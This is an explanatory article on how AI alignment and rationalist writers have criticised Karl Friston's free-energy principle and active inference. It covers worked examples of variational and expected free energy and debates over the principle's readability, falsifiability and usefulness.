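# Criticisms of the free-energy principle and active inference by AI alignment and rationalist writers

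## What the free-energy principle and active inference claim, and who the critics are

The neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London, proposed the free-energy principle. According to the principle, one can describe any system that persists as a distinct thing, from a bacterium to a brain, as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Friston and his colleagues developed active inference alongside the principle, as a theory of action in which an agent acts to make its observations fit a probability distribution that it "expects" or prefers.

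Since 2018, writers on the blog Slate Star Codex, the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, have criticised the free-energy principle and active inference from outside neuroscience. Many of them study or follow AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some have called Friston's work unreadable, others empty or mistaken, and active inference researchers and sympathisers have replied. The dispute depends on how a few terms are defined, and much of it arises because people use one name for several claims.

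### From Bayes' rule to free energy

Suppose an observer sees a wet pavement and wants to know whether it has rained. Rain is a hidden state of the world, s, and wetness is an observation, o. The observer starts with a prior p(s), the probability of each hidden state before looking, and a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each observation in each state. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of each state after looking:

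p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

The denominator, p(o), is hard to compute. It is the overall probability of the observation, found by adding up p(o|s) p(s) over every possible hidden state. That sum has two terms if the only states are rain and no rain, but 2^100 terms, roughly 10^30, if there are a hundred yes-or-no variables. The world outside a brain has far more than a hundred variables, so exact inference is intractable for problems of any realistic size.

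The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *The lure of free energy*, describes the usual way round this. Pick a family of distributions that are simple enough to compute with, and search it for the member q(s) that lies closest to the true posterior. Closeness here means a small KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler:

KL[q || p] = sum over s of q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

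That looks circular, since nobody can measure the distance to a posterior that nobody can compute. Variational free energy gets round the problem, and it takes two more definitions to see how. A generative model is a joint probability distribution p(o,s) over hidden states and the observations they cause, which is just the prior multiplied by the likelihood. Surprise is −ln p(o), the negative log probability of an observation under that model. It is a number and not a feeling, and it depends on the model: the same observation can have high surprise under one generative model and low surprise under another. Variational free energy is then

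F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

where E_q means an average taken over q. The middle expression contains only q and the generative model, and the observer has both, so F is computable even where the posterior is not. The right-hand expression explains why anyone would want to make it small. It is the distance from q to the true posterior, plus the surprise. The surprise does not contain q at all, so whatever change in q lowers F must also bring q closer to the posterior: the beliefs get better. And because a KL divergence is never negative, F can never fall below the surprise. It is an upper bound.

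For example, suppose the prior probability of rain is 0.2, and the pavement is wet with probability 0.9 if it has rained and 0.1 if it hasn't. Then p(wet) is 0.26, and the surprise of a wet pavement is 1.35 nats. An observer who ignores the evidence and keeps q at the prior has a free energy of 1.86 nats. Moving q to even odds lowers it to 1.43. Free energy reaches its minimum of 1.35 when q equals the true posterior, which gives rain a probability of 0.69, because the divergence is then zero and only the surprise remains.

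No belief can lower the free energy further while the pavement stays wet, but a different observation could. Under the same model, a dry pavement has a surprise of only 0.30 nats. If an agent can change what it observes, it can reduce free energy that way as well as by revising its beliefs, and the theory of action starts from this idea.

The name is an analogy with physics. Maren (2019), in *Derivation of the Variational Bayes Equations*, shows that F has the same form as the free energy of thermodynamics, an energy term minus an entropy term. She also quotes a paper in which Friston and his colleagues warn that variational free energy is a different quantity, which concerns information about hidden states rather than the physical states that carry the information. The comments under Schwarz's post show that this has confused readers for years when they expect the term to refer to heat and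 work.

### Three claims under one name

The least contentious claim is that brains interpret their sensory input by something close to Bayesian inference. A popular version is called predictive processing. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, explained it in an interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. In the older picture, the brain processes signals from the eye step by step into something more abstract. In predictive processing, the brain constantly runs a generative model that predicts what each receptor is about to register, and only the prediction error travels back up. Kulveit thought this was fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists. Steven Byrnes (2023), though a severe critic of Friston, begins *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* by agreeing that the human cortex has a generative model, learns from its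 prediction errors, and interprets its input in a way at least loosely like Bayesian inference.

Schwarz points out that even this claim is ambiguous. It may mean that the brain runs the variational algorithm, the search through simple distributions described above. That could be false, since the brain might use another method of approximation, such as drawing random samples. Or it may mean only that the brain approximates Bayesian inference somehow. Any method that gets close to the posterior also lowers free energy, so on this weaker reading, saying that the brain "minimises free energy" adds nothing to saying that it "is roughly Bayesian".

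The free-energy principle applies to much more than brains. The argument starts from the fact that a living thing stays within a tiny fraction of the states its matter could be in. A human body, for example, stays near 37 °C. If we treat the states such a system is typically found in as a probability distribution, then staying intact means staying in states of high probability, and so of low surprise. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, so a system that persists will look as if it were keeping its free energy low.

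To say where the system ends and its surroundings begin, Friston uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. As Maren describes it, the blanket has two parts. Sensory states act on the inside, and the inside does not act on them. Active states act on the outside, and the outside does not act on them. For a person one might think of the retina and the muscles: a cup on the table affects the brain only by way of the senses, and the brain affects the cup only by way of the body. Cup and brain remain correlated, of course. But someone who already knew the complete state of the blanket would learn nothing further about the brain by looking at the cup. (Whether real physical systems have blankets of this kind is a dispute of its own.)

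In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston addresses how literally to take the talk of inference in a bacterium. He answers that the foundational papers are full of phrases like "as if" and "appears to", and that these phrases matter. On his account, the mathematics provides an equivalence that lets one read the dynamics inside a Markov blanket as inference about the causes of what happens at the blanket. LessWrong's reference entry, *free energy principle*, says that the principle is mathematically true if its assumptions hold, so no experiment can refute it, though experiments can refute a process theory, meaning a proposal about how a particular system minimises free energy.

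Active inference is about how agents choose what to do, and it treats action as inference. In his conversation with Filan, Kulveit gave the example of a person who predicts that he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. His hand is empty, which creates a prediction error. He could remove the error by revising the prediction or by picking up the cup. Kulveit called this a bold and elegant idea, and said that neuroscientists dispute it far more than they dispute predictive processing.

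The idea has also changed over time, as *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes. In earlier work, an agent acted to lower its variational free energy at the present moment. In later work, which deals with sequences of actions, the agent compares whole plans and scores each by a different quantity, expected free energy. Most of the later argument over active inference concerns the planning version.

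These three claims can be judged separately. Good evidence that the cortex predicts its input would support predictive processing but have no bearing on bacteria. A proof of the free-energy principle would not show that people choose plans by expected free energy, and an engineer could build a useful robot that plans this way even if the principle turned out to be empty. Some sympathisers also separate active inference from the principle. Baltieri (2023), in *The free energy principle and the internal model principle*, writes that active inference would ideally follow from the principle "but it can stand without it". In his scheme, work on the principle tries to define what an agent is, while work on active inference assumes an agent and gives it something to minimise. Roman Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, defends both ideas but regards only active inference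 as a theory of agency, and thinks the principle merely inspired it.

The free-energy principle and active inference are hard to keep apart in the literature. A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes a 2018 interview in which Friston says he has taken to calling the free-energy principle "active inference". LessWrong defines the principle broadly enough to include minimising expected free energy through action, which Leventov places outside it. So when a critic attacks "the free-energy principle" and a defender replies with a success of active inference, they may be talking about different things.

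### How active inference scores a plan

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring as much reward as possible, where reward is a number attached to what happens. Active inference has no separate reward. It represents goals as prior preferences, a probability distribution over future observations, written here as p̃(o). If an agent "wants" to be warm, its p̃ puts most of its weight on warm readings. As Millidge and colleagues describe it, the agent supposes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions most probably led there, rather than working out what it must do to reach the goal.

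The word "prior" misleads people here, and Kulveit told Filan that he considered the terminology very unfortunate. Evidence changes an ordinary prior. If it also changed a preference for a normal body temperature, a person who got cold would come to expect being cold and do nothing about it. In the original literature these preferences are therefore "fixed priors". Evolution has set them and evidence cannot revise them, so a mismatch between the two persists until the world changes. Kulveit supposed that evolution fixes only a few simple ones, such as temperature, food and perhaps social status, and that people learn the rest. Someone who has lived through enough winters comes to believe that he will be wearing a sweater on cold days. On this theory that belief works as a goal, so he picks up the sweater on his way out.

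For a plan π, write q(o|π) for the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and q(s|π) for the hidden states it predicts. Expected free energy, G, is usually split in one of two ways. The first split is

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o,π) || q(s|π))]

Its first term measures how badly the predicted observations fit the prior preferences. The term after the minus sign is the information gain, which is how much the observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs about hidden states. Lower scores are better, so a plan does well if it leads to preferred outcomes, gives the agent a lot of information, or both. The agent then gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G).

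The other split, into risk and ambiguity, rearranges the same quantity:

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) || p̃(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))]

Risk is the KL divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy, H, of the observations given the hidden state, which measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew that state. Some papers define preferences over hidden states instead, and risk then compares predicted states with preferred ones.

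Suppose a boiler's pressure is equally likely to be high or low, and the agent has no preference between the two readings, so p̃ gives each a probability of one half. If the agent plans to consult a gauge that is always correct, preference fit contributes 0.69 nats and information gain subtracts 0.69, so G is zero. If it plans to consult a broken gauge that shows "high" or "low" at random, preference fit still contributes 0.69 but there is no information gain, so G is 0.69. Splitting G into risk and ambiguity gives the same totals, because risk is zero for both gauges and ambiguity is zero for the working gauge and 0.69 for the broken one. The agent therefore consults the working gauge, which has the lower G, even though it doesn't prefer either reading.

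Supporters count it as an advantage that expected free energy already includes a drive to explore. Designers of reinforcement learning systems have often had to add a bonus for exploring, with little justification except that it helps. How much of an advantage this is depends on where the formula for expected free energy comes from, which is contested. Millidge and colleagues, who work within the field, deny that it is simply variational free energy extended to future outcomes.

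### The critics and the defenders

People working on alignment wanted a general theory of goals and agency. Kulveit told Filan that something like a "physics of intelligent systems" would give them better chances than heuristics and experience. Leventov argued that a way of describing agents that does not depend on their architecture would be valuable, because nobody knows what architecture the first human-level AI will have.

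Schwarz's post, an early outside critique, was online by July 2015. The debate among rationalist and alignment writers took off with *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (Alexander, 2018), published on 5 March 2018. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, hoped to understand enough to follow Friston's account of depression. He drew on Schwarz for the mathematics. He also asked machine ethics researchers whether the principle, if right, would refute the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal.

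The LessWrong copy of the essay received 44 comments. Eli Sennesh, a doctoral student in a laboratory with ties to Friston's branch of neuroscience, explained the theory most persistently in the thread. He had presented it the previous March at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a way to turn a utility function into a probability distribution, and one commenter disputed that the two are exactly equivalent. The thread included both defenders and critics from the start, and some of the most useful criticism came from people who were trying to make the theory work.

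Some alignment writers apply the framework instead of arguing about it. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, for example, uses a model of human motivation that draws on active inference and examines how such a mind would complicate attempts to teach human values to machines. Millidge and colleagues examined expected free energy in the academic literature in 2020.

The sharpest exchange came in 2023, when Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the brain with AI safety in mind, published seven complaints against the free-energy principle as a theory of the whole brain. He thanked Sennesh and Beren Millidge for patiently trying to explain the principle to him. Leventov answered the complaints one by one on 3 March and found none of them both valid and strong. He conceded that papers on the principle often gloss over the step from it to active inference, and he added a serious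 objection to active inference as a general theory of agency.

In December 2024 Byrnes added an eighth complaint to his post, which is that people can want something without expecting it, and vice versa.

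## Readers' reports: the difficulty of understanding Friston

Well before rationalist writers took up Friston, scientists were complaining that they could not understand him. Early in his 2018 essay, Alexander quotes a passage from the journal *Neuropsychoanalysis*, most likely from a short review by Freed (2010). Its author had led a journal club in Columbia University's psychiatry department, where fifteen brain-imaging researchers spent an hour and a half on Friston's 2010 paper in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. The group included three statisticians, two physicists, a physical chemist and a nuclear physicist, and held well over $10 million in federal research grants, but could not make sense of the paper. The author then discussed it with a physicist from Princeton, a neurophysiologist from Stanford and a neurobiologist from Cold Spring Harbor, but still could not understand it.

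This is one anecdote, and ninety minutes is not long for a technical paper. But the journal publishes reviews for neuroscientists, so Friston's intended readers were among those who failed to understand the paper.

By 2018, readers' failure to understand Friston had become a running joke, with its own parody Twitter account. Shaun Raviv, in WIRED's *The Genius Neuroscientist Who Might Hold the Key to True AI* (2018), wrote that the account had 3,000 followers and that whole rooms of very smart people had tried and failed to grasp the free-energy principle. These reports are not independent, since people repeat jokes, and readers who understand a paper seldom say so publicly. Even so, there are enough reports to need explaining. Either Friston explains a difficult theory badly, or the theory has less content than its equations suggest.

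### Alexander's four meanings of "free energy"

Alexander wrote that he would normally have given up at this point. He went on because Friston was the most-cited living neuroscientist, had invented much of modern brain imaging, and could write lucidly about his own life. Alexander relied mostly on other people's explanations, including Maren's reading guide and Schwarz's post, on an interview Friston had given to the magazine *Alius*, and on conversations with neuroscientists who claimed a partial understanding. He said he was the wrong person for the job and wanted only a popular-science understanding. His essay is therefore better evidence about how well people had explained the theory by 2018 than about the papers.

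Alexander's main finding was that people use "free energy" in several senses. Two of them match readings that Schwarz had already distinguished, in which the brain either runs the variational algorithm or just approximates Bayes' rule somehow. Another concerns motivation. Friston said in the interview that creatures that minimise expected free energy act to resolve uncertainty. Alexander took this to mean that people have no other motive, and a neuroscientist he asked told him he had read it correctly. Finally, free energy seemed to him to be a way of formalising homeostasis, the process that keeps a body within livable limits.

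The shifts in meaning that Alexander noticed are real. The two claims about Bayes concern variational free energy, the claim about motivation concerns expected free energy, and homeostasis belongs to the free-energy principle in its widest form. Researchers in the field disagree about how variational and expected free energy are related. So if a reader in 2018 could not see how the senses fitted together, the cause was a gap in the theory as well as poor writing.

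Alexander gave the claim about motivation a fair hearing. Someone who has to choose between power, fame and sex must convert them into some common currency, so in a thin sense everyone has only one motive. What puzzled him was that the currency should be uncertainty, a word that already had a meaning. Why is uncertainty about life with a particular attractive person so compelling, when almost nobody cares to resolve their uncertainty about the middle letter of the Bible? (Two of his readers promptly counted the letters of the King James Version. The number is even, and the middle pair is "er".)

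The objection is stronger than its comic example suggests. If the letter is equally likely to be any of twenty-six, learning it brings 3.26 nats of information gain, nearly five times as much as reading the boiler gauge, and the formula for expected free energy has no term for whether the information is worth having. A modeller can still make the formula produce sensible behaviour by choosing suitable prior preferences, or by leaving the letter out of the agent's generative model. But then it is mostly those choices, rather than the general drive to reduce uncertainty, that explain why people go on dates and don't count letters.

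Alexander also had trouble following Friston's answer to an interview question about uncertainty. The interviewers mentioned experiments in which people were happiest with puzzles, which are neither fully predictable nor hopelessly random, and asked whether people might prefer a moderate amount of uncertainty. Friston said no, and argued at some length that the only sweet spot was the minimum of free energy. Alexander wrote that all he got from one long paragraph of this answer was a reference to Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who explains curiosity, art and humour as the pleasure of discovering that something complicated has a simple hidden order.

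Friston's explanation makes sense once one separates uncertainty that an agent can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot. An agent can learn nothing from pure noise, as with the broken gauge, or from a world it has already explored completely. Information gain is high only between these extremes, so an agent that seeks it will prefer puzzles without needing a separate preference for intermediate uncertainty. The reply was coherent, but because of how it was presented, a careful reader who strongly wanted to understand it came away with only one citation.

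Alexander had more trouble with the claim that the principle covers all living things. Friston told the interviewers that he had found a prototype of it at the age of eight, while watching woodlice in the garden. He realised that they moved faster in the sun and slower in the shade, which only made them look as if they were hunting for shelter. Alexander asked what woodlice had to do with the rest of the theory.

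If a garden has equal amounts of sun and shade, woodlice that turn at random and run four times as fast in the sun will spend about four-fifths of their time in the shade. An observer who knew only where the woodlice were usually found could describe them as if they expected to be in the shade and acted to make it so, although no woodlouse expects anything. Alexander similarly guessed that free energy, in its widest sense, might be a formal way to describe goal-directed behaviour without assuming any purpose.

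He also noticed that writers on the theory shift between making one's model accurate, which should make an agent explore, and avoiding surprise, which should keep it in a dark room. His closing summary treats free energy as a measure of the mismatch between things and what they are supposed to predict. Perception and thought change the model to fit the world, while action and homeostasis change the world or the body to fit the model, so all four reduce the same mismatch. He then wondered whether this was useful, just a way of looking at things, or meaningless, and asked for help.

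The summary is about right as an outline, and it agrees with what Friston said in the same interview about combining perception with action. So by the end of the essay, Alexander had understood roughly what the theory claims. He still could not find anything that followed from it, and clearer writing might not have changed that.

### Trying the theory on a bandit problem

The most informative report in the LessWrong thread came from a user called jamii, who had tried to use the theory. The year before, jamii had attended a guest lecture by Friston, questioned him afterwards, and spent the next few days working through the literature with a multi-armed bandit as the test case. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to choose between learning about other machines and playing the one that looks best so far. This is a small problem that every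 student of reinforcement learning meets early, and anyone with a general theory of action should be able to say what an agent would do in it.

jamii could not get that far. Very few of the papers contained concrete examples. Where there were examples, the authors often skipped important parts of the mathematics and used inconsistent or ambiguous notation. Friston did not seem to have released the code for his game-playing demonstrations. Nor did the papers all implement the same model.

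jamii leaned towards the view that "the emperor has no clothes", for reasons beyond the bad exposition. Many people claimed to understand the theory, but none of them had produced an accessible worked example. Nobody seemed to have used it to solve a new problem, or even a trivial old one. jamii also could find no good comparison with existing models that explained, for example, whether every set of prior preferences corresponds to a utility function, or what balance between exploring and exploiting the theory implies. jamii offered to look again if somebody produced a Python notebook that solved a standard problem such as the bandit.

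In jamii's view, Friston's paper *Reinforcement learning or active inference* came closest to a worked model. In it, a simulated car in a valley has to get up a hill. The car climbs because it predicts that it will, although one might expect an agent that avoids surprise to stay at the bottom. jamii thought that whoever understood why the car climbs might clear up the confusion.

Sennesh, the doctoral student in the thread, had read the paper closely and accused Friston of cheating. Friston first exposes the car to a world that teaches it the route, and allows it only to perceive and learn. Then he switches off the learning. Since the car can no longer revise its expectations, it can reduce the mismatch between expectation and observation only by moving, so it drives up the hill. The demonstration shows that an agent with frozen expectations will act to fulfil them. It does not explain why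 an agent that could still learn would not simply come to expect the valley floor. A reader needs to know that the learning was switched off to judge the result, and jamii, who was looking for exactly this kind of explanation, had missed it.

Another commenter, Qiaochu Yuan, tried to read Friston's paper on depression and gave up because of the jargon. He was also put off by repeated statements that the mean and the precision are sufficient statistics, meaning that those two numbers contain all the information the data provide about a distribution. This holds for the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution but not in general, so a reader must already know which distribution Friston has in mind.

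Charlie Steiner's complaint was nearly the opposite of Yuan's. A good tutorial could have helped Yuan, but Steiner wanted evidence or a derivation. He had read a short 2009 article by Friston and found it clear. He thought it proposed a definite model of perception and action and was not at all tautological, but he saw no reason to believe the model. The article referred him to the 2010 review for details, and he skimmed that for a derivation of the equations but found none. Steiner argued that most specific claims one could make about the brain are false, so a claim given without reasons is probably false too.

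### A language rather than a model

Sennesh agreed with jamii that the papers do not share a model, and thought this was to be expected. He wrote that Friston trained as a physicist and wants the free-energy principle to resemble a physical law more than a computer program. According to Sennesh, if you add variables for action to almost any program that does variational inference, you have implemented the principle "in some way". He compared the principle to supervised learning, the general method of training a system on labelled examples, rather than to a particular six-layer neural network trained for a particular job.

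On this reading, jamii's project could not have worked as planned. Asking what the free-energy principle does on a bandit problem is like asking what supervised learning predicts. Someone first has to choose a generative model of the slot machines, prior preferences and an approximation method, and different choices lead to different behaviour. This would explain why the papers vary without assuming that anyone was confused or dishonest.

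Sennesh wrote that the theory was "a hot mess" as an account of computation and psychology, but he defended its biology and rejected the charge that it was bullshit. He said that teaching someone the grammar of a programming language does not teach them how a particular video game works, but that learning such a language existed would still be a large advance for someone who had never heard of programming. When Steiner pressed him on the details of the 2009 article, Sennesh replied that he did not find it useful to take Friston so literally. He read Friston as he read other cognitive modellers, as someone who sets up a language and a set of techniques and shows their worth by applying them to data.

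If Sennesh is right, much of Alexander's trouble came from looking for a theory of motivation in a framework that cannot contain one until a modeller adds it. But Friston encouraged the search by telling his interviewers that minimising expected free energy explains curiosity and boredom. Sennesh made the related criticism that Friston answers questions about how a brain might compute something and then claims to have answered what it is computing.

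Sennesh's testimony about the difficulty carries more weight than most because he had overcome it. jamii found his first reply more informative than most of the papers and asked where he had learned it all. Sennesh answered that he had spent two years "banging my head" on free-energy papers and the ordinary literature on variational inference, after three years on other probabilistic models of the mind. He also reported that when he presented the material at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, everyone there was exactly as confused as Alexander, though they were used to mathematics and had a sympathetic expert explaining it in person.

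### Explanations, textbooks and worked problems

In the same thread Sennesh tried to explain active inference step by step, using the example of someone who wants to eat a slice of pizza. He began with ordinary variational inference, writing P for the generative model, H for the hidden causes, D for the sense data and Q for the simpler distribution that approximates the posterior. He then added the body to the model, with D′ standing for what the person senses of their own limbs and muscles. This addition alone helps with prediction, because it separates changes in the world from those caused by the person's own movements.

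Q then gets a new adjustable part, the motor command M. An ordinary parameter in Q has to fit the data as they are, but the body moves to match M, so M and the body adjust to each other. Finally, the goal is set by fixing a variable in P to "eating pizza". The person cannot lower free energy by imagining the taste, because the part of Q that describes the senses must still fit the actual sensory data. Only M can still adjust, so it shifts towards whatever the body would be doing if the person were eating pizza. The arm moves, new sensations arrive, and the cycle repeats until the pizza is in the mouth.

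This is far easier to follow than the passages Alexander couldn't understand, but it has a flaw. Sennesh wrote the new model as P(D|D′)P(D′|H), so once you know the position of the body, what the eyes register no longer depends on whether there is a pizza on the table. Another commenter later asked why it was not P(D|D′,H)P(D′|H), which restores that dependence, but nobody answered. Sennesh had warned that he was simplifying towards "planning as inference", an older idea in AI, because he thought "pure" active inference too complicated and badly written to give anyone a useful intuition.

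Paul Christiano's comments have a similar limitation. He said he knew nothing about the discussion, then briefly explained that the same algorithms can find good explanations for data and good plans for reaching a goal. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that she finally understood what active inference was about. But Christiano suspected that Friston meant something much more complicated, and he doubted that it was true of people. The two clearest explanations in the thread were therefore mainly about planning as inference. They show that active inference is close to a simple, respectable idea, but they leave the reader unsure what Friston has added to it.

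More formal teaching material appeared later, including a 2022 textbook, *Active Inference*, by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. Judging by one reader's *Notes reading K. Friston et al’s Active Inference*, its second chapter starts with Bayes' rule, explains why the posterior is intractable, and only then introduces surprise, much as a statistics course might. This answers the complaint that a newcomer had nowhere to begin. *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2025), a tutorial in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, gives the equations without the surrounding theory. It won't help readers who are puzzled by the woodlice, but it addresses jamii's complaint about skipped mathematics, though only for the version of the theory in which time passes in steps.

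Researchers also tried the test that jamii had proposed. Less than three years after the comment, Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021) applied active inference to multi-armed bandits. Beren Millidge had meanwhile set out to build larger agents. He recalls in *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024) that when he began his doctorate, around 2018, people had applied active inference only to fairly trivial problems on small grids. He replaced the hand-built tables in those models with neural networks, as designers of reinforcement learning systems do, and got results similar to theirs. In 2018 jamii had reason to think that nobody had used the theory on standard problems, but that is no longer true.

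None of this material answers Steiner's objection. A textbook can explain a derivation more clearly, and a bandit agent can show that the equations can be implemented, but neither is a reason to think that brains work this way.

### From "hard to read" to "nothing there"

The most sweeping criticism in the 2018 thread came from a commenter called Shannon, who argued that Friston's work is impenetrable and that the simplified versions are either just as bad or confused. Shannon thought it should be possible to explain the idea clearly if it were revolutionary, and added that nobody had used it to achieve anything remarkable. Shannon called this "strong evidence that this is probably pointless".

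In that argument, the lack of results was stronger evidence than readers' failure to understand Friston. Failed readings mostly reflect the quality of the prose. Writing bad enough to stop one statistician will probably stop the next, whether the theory is deep or empty, so a hundred such reports add little to the first ten. A sound theory, however, usually yields worked examples as people take it up, and an empty one has trouble doing so. Some of the evidence for a lack of results has since gone out of date.

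Another commenter asked jamii for a historical example of someone who had a key insight but met all the "emperor has no clothes" criteria. Nobody in the thread named one. Without such examples, or a count of obscure theories that came to nothing, it is hard to say how much obscurity should lower one's opinion of a theory. One reader of Alexander's essay likened Friston to Stephen Wolfram, whose book *A New Kind of Science* struck that reader as proof that brilliant people with good work behind them can become cranks. Someone else pointed out that experts had mostly dismissed Wolfram, whereas experts in Friston's field seemed to see merit in his ideas.

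In 2023, a commenter on *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* admitted to not knowing enough neuroscience to judge between Byrnes and Leventov, who had cited an experiment with cultured neurons in favour of active inference. The commenter proposed to go by who wrote more clearly, because people who can explain something simply usually understand it. The commenter found Byrnes easy to understand and the proponents of active inference hard to follow, and concluded that Byrnes was probably more reliable.

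Leventov objected that Byrnes's post was easy to read but poor. He thought many of its positions were bare opinions and that Byrnes had largely misunderstood the principle, though he partly excused him because the literature is confusing. In philosophical writing about AI safety, Leventov looks for cited sources and some knowledge of analytic philosophy. The commenter was not persuaded, and said that if readers kept forming the same low opinion, the people who had produced the literature were to blame.

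The commenter's rule is sensible for someone who cannot check the argument, because people who don't understand a subject find it hard to explain the steps. But while it helps a reader choose whom to trust, it works badly as a test of a particular claim, since a clear writer can be wrong. Leventov's rule has the same weakness, because a confused writer can cite many sources. Leventov also hurt his own case by conceding that he had only skimmed the neuron paper beyond its abstract, which the commenter emphasized.

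Leventov had already defined a goal in a few sentences before the commenter proposed going by the clearer writer. He described it as a probability distribution over future observations that an agent pursues by minimising expected free energy, and asked which part was still confusing. The commenter replied by asking why one should not use a utility function, since the probabilities seemed only to reshuffle the terms, and did not point to any unclear step. That is a criticism of the theory's usefulness, which one can only make after understanding the definition. Yet after Leventov had answered and admitted to skimming the neuron paper, the commenter called it all "obscurantism". When people say that active inference is incomprehensible, they sometimes mean that they don't see the point of it, even though they understand it.

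The best check on the inference is to ask people who persisted what they found. In *On the Free Energy Principle*, Reimer (2020) describes discovering the principle around 2013, falling in love with it, and working slowly through Friston's papers over several years while seeking out criticism. He still counted it among his favourite ways of seeing the world, but marked his notes "uncertain". This is some evidence that the material is worth the effort, though someone who has studied it for years is not a neutral judge of that.

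Millidge's testimony is harder to dismiss because he spent what he calls a very large amount of time on the "convoluted maths", made contributions that others in the field recognised, and believes he had reached the frontier of the subject in 2020 and 2021. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference*, he reports finding beautiful ideas about treating decisions as problems of inference, which contradicts the view that there is nothing of substance behind the equations. He also found that active inference is very close to reinforcement learning and has no "secret sauce" that would make it do better on practical tasks, and he came to think the evidence from neuroscience quite weak.

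A reader who finds a gap in a derivation usually can't tell whether the author left the step out to save space or doesn't have it. Millidge looked for a clear derivation of expected free energy and found none. When he tried to construct his own, he concluded that the published derivations were either incorrect or largely circular.

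## Does the principle say anything, and does it help?

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes grants that the principle is true but argues that it is too trivial to tell anyone how a brain works. Not everyone accepts that it is true; Biehl (2020) found a counterexample to the original version of its central lemma. Byrnes reports no experiments and relies instead on an argument and some imaginary systems, including a thermostat and a lizard, which are simple enough that a reader can check much of what he claims.

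### True by definition

Byrnes takes the premise behind the free-energy principle to be something like "it's a thing with homeostasis and bodily integrity". A theorem adds nothing to its premises. Fermat's Last Theorem took more than three centuries to prove, but it follows from the axioms, and in that sense it is a fancy way of writing 0 = 0. Likewise, anything that can be derived from the free-energy principle can also be derived from the premise about bodily integrity, without mentioning free energy. Byrnes concludes that he can ignore the principle unless it proves useful.

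He also proposes testing any claim that the principle implies that organisms do X by trying to imagine a very simple thing that keeps itself intact without doing X. If such a thing is possible, the principle does not imply X.

In the comments under his post, Byrnes tested the typical claim that an agent learns an internal model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. He imagined a simple organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. It would have nothing to learn, so it would not evolve any machinery for learning. Yet it would persist, and the principle would apply to it. The principle therefore does not imply that an agent learns a model. A charitable reader could take the claim to mean that learning a model may help an organism survive, but that was already obvious.

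Before Byrnes called the principle unfalsifiable, Friston had said so himself in the interview that Alexander quoted in 2018. He compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action, a general statement from which physicists derive equations of motion, and said one could do little with the free-energy principle except ask whether measurable systems conform to it.

Some of Alexander's readers found this too convenient. One proposed a rival "framework" in which invisible gremlins operate the human brain, and asked how anyone could rank Friston's above it if evidence no longer counted. Another replied that people judge a framework by whether it helps them invent good theories, as they do with interpretations of quantum mechanics. Someone else compared falsification to a factory's final inspection, arguing that finished theories have to pass it but unfinished ones have to meet other standards,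 such as whether they could ever lead to a testable theory.

Friston and his collaborators have since made the defence more explicit. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, say that trying to falsify the principle is a category error, like trying to falsify calculus. They describe such principles as mathematical structures with no empirical content, a point for which they cite Mel Andrews, who has written on the principle in the journal *Biology & Philosophy*.

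This answers critics who reject the principle because it is unfalsifiable, but not Byrnes, who says Fermat's theorem is unfalsifiable too and doesn't object to it. If the principle has no empirical content, then no fact about brains follows from it alone, which is what Byrnes concludes.

### Noether's theorem or trivia

A statement can be true by definition and still be informative, because people don't see all the consequences of a definition at once. Byrnes gives the example of Noether's theorem, which says that if the laws of physics have a symmetry, some corresponding quantity never changes. The laws are the same in every direction, so a molecule drifting through dark, empty space keeps its angular momentum. A physicist could prove this without citing the theorem, but would in effect have to prove the theorem first. People who try to avoid Noether's theorem keep needing it, whereas they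 can ignore a pointless piece of mathematical trivia, which is just as certain, and never miss it.

Byrnes considers the free-energy principle trivia because every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it. He accepts that the cortex predicts its input, but that idea is older than the principle, and people can understand it without the principle.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov cites the experiment with cultured neurons as a result that would be hard to make sense of without the principle. He points out that Friston's side also uses Noether's theorem as an example. He quotes *On Bayesian Mechanics*, a 2023 paper by Ramstead, Friston and six others, which puts the free-energy principle in the same class as the theorem. In that paper's account, scientists use a principle to derive a mechanical theory (a set of equations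 of motion), then apply that theory to a particular system, where experiments can test it. This explains how a principle without content could help produce theories with content, but it doesn't show that the free-energy principle has helped in the way Noether's theorem has.

A commenter under Byrnes's post objected that his complaints would also condemn Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of describing a physical system's motion in terms of positions and momenta. The commenter argued that it is also almost an unfalsifiable tautology, applies to atoms and stars alike, and often makes simple problems look harder. Byrnes replied that Hamiltonian mechanics passes his test, because a friend who refused to learn it would still come across it when working out which quantities a system conserves or doing almost anything in quantum mechanics.

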